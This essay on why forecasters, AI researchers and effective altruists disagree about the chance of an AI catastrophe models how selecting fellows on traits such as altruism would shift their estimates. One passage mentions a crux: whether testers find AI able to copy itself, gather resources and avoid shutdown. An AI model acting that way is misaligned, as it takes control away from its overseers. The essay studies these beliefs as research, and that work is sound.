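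The size of the gap also makes quick agreement unlikely. To move from 0.10% to 25%, a sceptic who reasons by the rules of probability needs evidence that is about 330 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and few conversations provide evidence that strong.

Scholars can be stubborn about other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on such subjects said someone had changed their beliefs to some extent, 24% said no one had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

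### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely each answer was and what they would think about the risk if it turned out to be true.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair, the sceptic initially put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would hardly change, widening their disagreement. If testers didn't find them, the concerned participant's estimate would fall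 to 19.4%. Both thought this more likely, so on average they expected the answer to narrow their gap by about 5%.

By this measure, different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. But the measure depends on people knowing how they would react to news, and they may not. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several gave policy as their reason for lowering those estimates during the project.

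The sceptics and the concerned group differed more about the longer term. They agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but disagreed about how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also expected the transition to take far longer. They spread their probability of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, while the concerned group concentrated it before 2100.

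### Worldviews, values and temperament

Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting assumptions behind these disagreements. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Concerned participants tended to think that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven less intelligent species to extinction on most continents. People who start from such different assumptions have different priors in the sense that matters for Aumann's result.

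The concerned participants and the sceptics also disagreed about what counts as evidence. If experts chosen by the concerned team agreed by 2030 that someone had found a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling advanced AI, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics generally wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they believed an argument that it could.

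The two groups also differed in whom they trusted. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. Concerned participants would learn much more than sceptics if well-known safety researchers became less worried, which would teach the median sceptic nothing. The organisers think people treated their peers' changes of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than simply following the group, but the data can't rule out conformity.

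The discussions provide some evidence against an explanation based on values. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity call for the same policy response. These sceptics seem to care about extinction as much as their opponents do but think it far less likely. However, Rosenberg and colleagues did not give participants a questionnaire about moral values, and sceptics who volunteer for a project on extinction probably care about it more than other sceptics do.

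The study didn't measure personality, but it suggests that personality may contribute to the disagreement. Sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more fully than the concerned group, so they may be more conscientious. Early reviewers of the project guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience.

Neither guess is well supported. The organisers had asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and invited them to three sessions with experts, which accounts for some of their extra hours. Superforecasters earn their title by patiently answering long lists of questions, so they would probably seem conscientious compared with almost anyone. The concerned participants may also have had less time outside their jobs. The research appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

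### Forecasts that have come due

Predictions about 2100 can't be scored yet, but some of the shorter-term ones can. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

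These results weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI. Most evidence of their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, where it is often right to assume that little will change. That assumption has led them to underestimate AI progress. If progress keeps exceeding their forecasts, some of the danger that sceptics expected in later centuries would fall in this one, and their estimates of the risk by 2100 should rise.

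The concerned participants' track record doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe, because someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about whether AI will act against people. In 2022, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments but still disagreed about extinction. In the later project, progress in many AI abilities would do little to settle the disagreement, because participants mainly disagreed about what capable systems would do.

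The scores are most useful for comparing priors, since forecasters who started from the wrong assumption about the pace of change score worse. They can't test values. The tournament's follow-up doesn't seem to have compared forecasters by personality or moral outlook, so it is unknown whether open-minded or altruistic people predicted AI progress any better.

### Longtermists and members focused on poverty

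Effective altruists share many of the same books, arguments and friends, which should reduce differences in the evidence they have seen, but they still disagree about which problems matter most. Among the 226 effective altruists who took the expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus scales, 48% chose existential risk or longtermism as the most important cause and 34% chose global poverty.

The longtermists averaged 5.9 on expansive altruism and 6.2 on effectiveness-focus, while the poverty-focused members averaged 5.3 and 5.8. These gaps are about 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen longtermist would outscore a randomly chosen poverty-focused member about 69% of the time on the first scale and 64% on the second. Longtermists also identified more strongly with the movement, which tends to go with higher scores on both scales. But judging by those correlations, stronger identification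 would account for only about 0.15 standard deviations of each gap.

Part of the gap in expansive altruism may come from that scale's statement about future people. If longtermists rated it two points higher on average, that alone would account for more than half of the 0.6-point difference in scores. None of the effectiveness-focus statements mentions the future, so the gap in effectiveness-focus is better evidence of a real difference in outlook.

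Choosing a cause means judging what to prioritize. The researchers did not report asking either kind of member how probable a catastrophe is, so the comparison doesn't show which kind gives higher estimates.

Larger surveys of the movement suggest that views about evidence matter as much as values. Respondents to the 2022 *EA Survey* rated global poverty and AI risk highest among causes, and more engaged members leaned further towards longtermist causes. Agreement with an abstract statement of longtermism correlated at .46 with favouring longtermist causes over near-term ones. Agreement with a statement about low-probability, high-impact efforts predicted this preference about equally well. Willingness to back such efforts depends partly on how much weight a person gives to uncertain arguments, which was also one of the main differences between the sceptical and concerned forecasters.

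By 2024, animal welfare had joined the highest-rated causes for the first time. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents to that year's survey thought each cause should receive significant resources. Most members therefore don't fall neatly into separate camps for AI and other causes.

An optional section of the 2018 survey, which 1,602 members answered at least in part, comes closest to testing temperament. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating for poverty and mental health from their average for AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and other existential risks. Members who more often imagine things from other people's point of view, and those with more empathic concern, leaned slightly less towards existential risks. After the researchers accounted for age and sex, they found no clear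 link with need for cognition or any of the Big Five personality traits.

That result counts against the guess that openness distinguishes people who worry about AI from people who don't, at least within the movement. It isn't conclusive, because the score again measures priorities and combines AI with other risks. Members also resemble one another on many traits, which makes correlations with those traits weaker than in the general population.

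### Personality and moral values in alignment research

In 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably pursue human values. The company, which also does alignment research, recruited participants through two online forums and measured their personality and moral values.

The effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers, by roughly 0.34 and 0.30 standard deviations respectively, as calculated from the published statistics. They also valued compassion more and liberty less. Neither group valued tradition much. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers.

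Some of the difference in agreeableness may be due to gender. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and almost nine to one among the alignment researchers. If women score half a standard deviation higher than men on agreeableness, the difference in gender ratios would account for about a third of the gap.

Comparisons with the public are less reliable. AE Studio reported that both groups were more neurotic than the general population, but its comparison data seem to have come only from Brazil. The 2018 survey found that men in the movement were less neurotic than other men their age. These conflicting results make it risky to attribute fear of AI to an anxious temperament.

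AE Studio also trained a simple machine learning model to predict the alignment researchers' opinions from their questionnaire scores, and it did better than chance. The most useful predictor of support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development was how much they valued liberty. People who dislike coercion may object to a government ban even if they think AI is dangerous, so support for a pause may be a poor measure of how much risk they see.

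Traits predict some opinions within the field, but no published study of experts, forecasters or effective altruists appears to have measured moral values or personality alongside estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. For now, the evidence that disagreement comes from different priors is stronger than the evidence that it comes from different values, partly because researchers have looked for differences in priors more directly.

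Members' beliefs about one another could also affect their estimates. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated AI risk as a cause at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted that the community would rate it at 4.43. A newcomer who treats the supposed consensus as evidence would be relying on more agreement than exists.

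## How selecting on these traits would shift AI catastrophe estimates

No published study appears to have measured altruism, thinking styles or moral views among a programme's applicants and then recorded the AI catastrophe estimates of those admitted, so the effect of this kind of selection is unknown. But a standard formula gives the size of the shift for any assumed correlation between a trait and those estimates, which helps show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

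### A fellowship that admits one applicant in ten

Suppose a fellowship on AI risk receives 1,000 applications and admits the 100 people who score highest on expansive altruism, without asking applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

If the altruism scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. This number is the selection intensity, and it equals the height of the curve at the cut-off (0.1755) divided by the share admitted (0.10). If altruism correlates .3 with the estimate, the fellows' estimates should average 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53, standard deviations above those of all applicants. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the estimates converts this into the units of the estimates themselves:

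shift = correlation × selection intensity × standard deviation of the estimates

Plant breeders use the same formula to predict how much plants' underlying genetic value will improve when they select plants by their rank on an index of visible traits (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2020, *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*). Personnel psychologists use a version for job applicants, which O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* presents as a table.

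People's probability estimates don't follow a bell curve, because they can't fall below zero and most are low. The example therefore uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of −2.94.

The example uses assumed values, not measurements of real applicants. The median applicant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, so about two thirds of applicants would give estimates between 1% and 19%.

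With a correlation of .1, the shift is 0.1 × 1.755 × 1.5, or about 0.26. That raises the log-odds from −2.94 to −2.68, which is a probability of 6.4%. A correlation of .3 raises the median to 10.4%. The table also shows less and more selective programmes:

| Correlation between trait and estimate | Top half admitted | Top tenth admitted | Top hundredth admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.3% |
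| .2 | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| .3 | 7.0% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 1 (choosing on the estimate itself) | 15% | 42% | 74% |

The bottom row shows direct selection, where the programme chooses people by the estimate itself. Its figures are the average log-odds of the people admitted, converted to probabilities, and are slightly higher than the medians. For the top tenth, the true median would be 38% instead of 42%. In the other rows, the difference is negligible.

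Indirect selection has a much smaller effect than direct selection, but it can still change how a group looks from outside. Under these assumptions, 31% of all applicants put the risk above 10%. Among the fellows, that share would be 37% with a correlation of .1 and 51% with a correlation of .3. With the higher correlation, a newspaper could truthfully report that most fellows put the risk above 10%, although they may have seen no more evidence than the rejected applicants.

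### How much the assumptions matter

The 5% median has some support. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an average 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

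The assumed spread may be too narrow, since it gives a mean of about 10%, while the AI researchers' mean was 16.2%. Matching their mean would take a standard deviation of about 2.4. Selecting the top tenth would then raise the median from 5% to 7.4% with a correlation of .1 and to 15.7% with a correlation of .3. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There’s A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* also points to a wide spread, quoting the same survey's finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of a very bad outcome at around 10% or more.

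Real selectors also measure traits imperfectly, which makes the shift smaller. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* accounts for this by multiplying the selection intensity by the accuracy of selection and by the correlation between the trait the breeder selects for and the trait that changes with it. If interviewers' ratings of altruism correlate .5 with applicants' actual altruism, and the ratings are otherwise unrelated to beliefs about AI, a correlation of .3 becomes .15. The fellows' median would then be 7.2% instead of 10.4%.

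Most programmes look for several traits at once. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* explains that the formula still works for a combined score if it uses that score's correlation with the outcome. If expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus each correlated .1 with the estimate, their sum would correlate about .13 with it, given the .23 correlation between the two traits in the original American survey. Selecting the top tenth on the sum would give a median of 6.9%, compared with 6.4% for either trait alone.

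Selection criteria can also offset each other. Among the New York University students, finding the AI argument plausible correlated .15 with agreement with effective altruism and −.13 with SAT scores, while agreement and SAT scores were unrelated. An equally weighted sum of the two would correlate only about .01 with finding the argument plausible, so a programme that selected such students equally for both would barely change the group's view of the argument.

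### Who applies in the first place

The formula compares fellows with applicants, but applicants may already differ a great deal from everyone else, perhaps as much as the audience at the Harvard event differed from the AI researchers. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers. In log-odds, this difference is nearly four times the shift from admitting only the top tenth of applicants on a trait that correlates .3 with the estimate.

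Self-selection doesn't explain all of the difference, since the audience had to assume that nobody slows AI down, and AI had advanced considerably in the two and a half years between the surveys. Still, the wording of a fellowship's advertisement could matter more than how the fellowship scores applicants' altruism. "Spend a summer preventing AI catastrophe" selects for belief in the risk fairly directly, and much more than "spend a summer on important global problems" does.

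Later selection also appears to have a larger effect when the applicants are already worried. If the median applicant puts the risk at 20%, admitting the top tenth raises the median to 25% with a correlation of .1 and to 36% with a correlation of .3. These shifts are the same size in log-odds as before, but larger in percentage points because the starting estimate is higher.

### What the student survey implies

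The closest real example of a group chosen on these traits is the 83 New York University students who were most sympathetic to effective altruism, 8.8% of the sample. Membership in this group correlated .08 with finding the AI argument plausible and .20 with accepting the existential risk argument. This means members scored about 0.28 and 0.7 standard deviations higher than the other students on these two measures (each correlation divided by √(0.088 × 0.912)).

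These are gaps between the group and the other students. The selection formula compares a group with everyone, including its own members, and by that measure the shifts are slightly smaller, at 0.26 and 0.64. The formula predicts almost the same shifts, 0.27 and 0.63, for a group chosen only for its agreement with effective altruism, given that agreement correlated .15 and .35 with the two arguments and the selection intensity for the top 8.8% is 1.81.

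If probability estimates also shifted by 0.26 standard deviations, the median in the fellowship example would rise from 5% to about 7%. This would be a guess about real fellows, because neither plausibility nor agreement with an argument about priorities is a probability. The students also qualified for the group partly by agreeing with effective altruism and wanting to learn more about it, so their results don't show what selecting on the two trait scales alone would do. The gap for the AI argument could be from about 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations, which would put the median between 5.3% and 9.4%.

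The correlation might even be negative for some traits. The Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which measures concern for the distant future, correlated −.09 with estimates of the chance of human extinction within 100 years, but this wasn't statistically significant, so the true correlation could be zero. If the correlation with estimates of AI catastrophe were also −.09, admitting only the top tenth on that scale would lower the median estimate from 5% to 4%.

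### Why a trait might go with higher estimates

A shift in estimates is independent of evidence if the people selected would give higher estimates than others even after seeing and understanding exactly the same evidence. The formula can't show whether this is the case, because it uses only the size of the correlation and not its cause. There are four main possibilities:

| What happens | Do estimates differ at admission? | Is the difference independent of evidence? |
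|---|---|---|
| People with the trait find better evidence | Yes, if they have already looked for it | No |
| The trait changes only how much extinction matters to them | No | There is no difference to explain |
| The trait changes how they judge the same evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Membership changes both the trait and the estimate | No, but they may differ later | It depends on how members come to change their minds |

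People who enjoy effortful thinking may estimate the risk differently because they have better evidence. They may read technical papers on AI that other people skip, then raise or lower their estimates depending on whether the papers contain good reasons for concern or reassurance. Field found a weak link between knowing AI safety ideas and taking the risks seriously, which fits this explanation, though taking the risks seriously may instead lead people to learn the ideas. The link appeared even though his respondents had all taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year.

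Reading more doesn't necessarily give people better evidence. If ten fellows agree after reading the same persuasive book, their agreement reflects one argument, so it is weaker evidence than ten independent investigations would be.

Altruistic applicants may give more moral weight to future generations and so want society to spend more on reducing a 5% risk, while still thinking the risk is 5%. Selecting them would change the programme's priorities but not its estimates. The existing data fit this explanation best. People who scored high on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale thought extinction would be worse but did not think it was more likely, and the students' agreement with effective altruism correlated more strongly with accepting the existential risk argument than with accepting the AI argument.

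Caring more could still affect estimates indirectly. Someone horrified by the idea of extinction may read more about it, and what she reads may change her estimate. Whether her estimate becomes more accurate depends on whether she also reads the best counterarguments.

Temperament can affect judgment directly, so two people can read the same paper and come away with different estimates. One may be quicker to accept long chains of reasoning about events that have never happened, while the other may distrust any such argument. If a programme selects people of the first kind, their agreement partly reflects their temperament. This is the clearest case of a shift in estimates that is independent of evidence. The SAT result might reflect a shift in the opposite direction, since the researchers suspect that high scorers are more critical of radical claims.

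Selecting people who take strange arguments seriously could make estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate if most people dismiss unfamiliar dangers too readily, though for reasons that have little to do with the evidence on AI.

**Membership.** Joining effective altruism could raise both people's scores on a trait and their estimates, even if the trait and the estimate have no effect on each other. Suppose half the participants in a survey are members, and members average one standard deviation higher on both measures. The correlation across all participants would be .20 even if there were none within either group. A recruiter who used this correlation to predict the effect of screening newcomers would expect a median of 8.2% in the fellowship example, but the actual median at admission would still be 5%.

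The estimates might then rise during the programme. The rise reflects evidence if strong arguments change fellows' minds, but mostly doesn't if they copy respected colleagues or want to fit in. Several of these processes can affect the same person, who might join because she is altruistic, read more because she cares, and then move closer to her friends' estimates.

### Why surveying the recruits can mislead

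A programme director would probably miss indirect selection if she checked for it by asking her fellows for their estimates and seeing whether the more altruistic ones gave higher numbers. The fellows all scored high on altruism, so their scores vary much less than the applicants' did, which weakens the correlation. A correlation of .30 among all applicants would fall to about .13 among the top tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the director would need about 480 fellows, compared with about 85 applicants drawn from the whole pool.

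With the altruism scores of all applicants, she could correct for the narrower range. But the correction doesn't work well if the selectors also relied on impressions they never wrote down.

Selecting on two traits can even reverse the correlation between them. Suppose the fellowship adds each applicant's altruism score to a score for concern about AI and admits the top tenth on the total. A moderately altruistic applicant gets in only if she is very worried about AI, while an extremely altruistic one can get in without much worry. Among the fellows, the more altruistic people will therefore tend to be less worried. If the two scores correlate .30 among all applicants, they correlate about −.52 among the fellows. If they are uncorrelated among applicants, the correlation among the fellows is about −.71.

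The fellows would be both more altruistic and more worried about AI than the applicants, and the negative correlation between altruism and worry would come entirely from the admissions rule. The director could easily mistake that correlation for evidence that altruism protects people against alarm about AI.

Something similar may have happened at the Harvard event. Before the talk, attendees who had heard a lot about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as those who had heard little. This might mean that exposure to the arguments makes no difference. Alternatively, people who knew little may have come only if they were already worried, while better-informed people came for other reasons, such as to hear a well-known speaker. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it included only attendees.

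### How to test it directly

The most useful study would ask all applicants to a fellowship to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before anyone decides whom to admit. The question should specify a date and what counts as a catastrophe, and should not mention anyone else's estimate, which could anchor the answers. Applicants would also need to trust that the selectors won't see their answers. Otherwise, those who think the selectors prefer worried people might exaggerate.

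Researchers could then correlate the estimates with the traits across all applicants. Detecting a correlation of .1 with 80% probability requires about 780 applicants. Comparing the average estimates of admitted and rejected applicants would require about 2,300 if the programme admits one in ten, because this comparison ignores trait differences within each group. Few programmes are large enough to do this alone, but several could use the same questions and combine their data.

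To measure the effect of membership, researchers could compare applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed out. An applicant who scores 80 is very similar to one who scores 79, so if the cut-off is 80, admission is nearly random between them. If those just above the cut-off gave much higher estimates a year later than those just below it, the programme would be the likely cause. This design needs a strict cut-off and many applicants close to it. It could also underestimate the effect if rejected applicants join a similar programme elsewhere.

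Following both groups for several years would show whether people change their minds or whether those with lower estimates leave. Researchers would have to keep surveying people who leave the groups, which is hard. Even at the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for only 89 of about 180 attendees. Another 40 answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. If a study lost half its participants over three years, researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining members had become more worried or the less worried ones had left.

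An experiment could test whether a trait changes how people judge the same evidence. Researchers would measure the trait, randomly assign people to read strong arguments for either concern or reassurance, and ask for their estimates before and after. If people with a high need for cognition responded more to good arguments in both directions, selecting them would make a group more responsive to evidence. If they raised their estimates after the warnings but barely changed them after the reassurance, that would suggest a bias towards alarm. The Harvard event partly resembles this experiment because the moderator raised counterarguments during some of the 35-minute conversation, but everyone heard the same mixture of arguments and nobody measured their traits.

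Scoring forecasts by fellows and rejected applicants would show whether the fellows are more accurate. Both groups could predict whether certain events, such as serious AI incidents, will happen within a year, and do the same for unrelated risks. If the fellows overestimated every kind of disaster, their high AI estimates would probably reflect a general tendency to overestimate risk.

Small biases take many questions to detect, however. Suppose each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 10.4%. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With this method, it would take about 500 independent questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. Short-term questions also don't cover everything that determines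 whether AI causes a catastrophe.

### Could selection make the estimates more accurate?

Every group of experts is a selected group. Cardiologists chose to study the heart, medical schools chose them for their ability, and nobody thinks a random sample of the public would make better diagnoses. The public's 5% estimate of extinction from any cause also depends heavily on how the question is worded, so it isn't a neutral baseline. If reflective people who care about strangers look harder at a neglected danger, a programme that selects them may get better estimates because its members differ from the public.

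Recent forecasts give this argument some support. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months and found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Even so, the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematical problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. People who had chosen to follow AI unusually closely were therefore often more accurate than people who hadn't.

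But Todd scored forecasts of progress, not of catastrophe. The leaders of AI companies also did well, erring only slightly towards optimism, yet they have a financial interest in rapid progress and chose careers that depend on it. A group selected for a belief looks accurate when events happen to match that belief. Cardiologists gain expertise through training and feedback from patients, neither of which altruism provides. The claim that selecting altruists improves accuracy therefore needs evidence that they know more or judge better, such as the forecasting scores described above.

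Selection may also affect which arguments people hear. Someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe convincing may make a career of working on it, while someone who finds it absurd has little reason to spend years writing a rebuttal. After a decade, the arguments for concern will be more polished than the objections, even if the objections are equally sound. A reflective newcomer who reads everything available could then become more concerned without making any mistake in her reasoning.

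Critics have made similar points about surveys of experts. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares quoting AI risk surveys without caveats to citing the beliefs of philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. It adds that the least speculative people may not have replied because they thought the whole subject was stupid.

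When few people respond to a survey, selection on these traits could shift its results considerably. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, though the organisation considers its methods much stronger than is typical and notes that a comparable survey had a response rate of only 4%. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 18% would appear as 40%. There is no direct evidence of a difference that large.

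Selection can also lower estimates. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose careers in AI may be those who see less danger in it. Forecasters who become very worried about AI may likewise leave general forecasting to work on AI safety, leaving a more sceptical group behind. Selection affects every group's estimates, so comparing a fellowship with AI researchers or superforecasters shows how the groups differ but not which one is biased.

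An outsider could try to correct the fellows' estimates for selection. With a correlation of .3 and one applicant in ten admitted, selection multiplies the typical odds by about 2.2, so dividing the fellows' odds by 2.2 would bring their median from 10.4% back to 5%. This correction is right if temperament caused the whole difference, but if the fellows gave higher estimates because they had read better evidence, it would remove the effect of that evidence.
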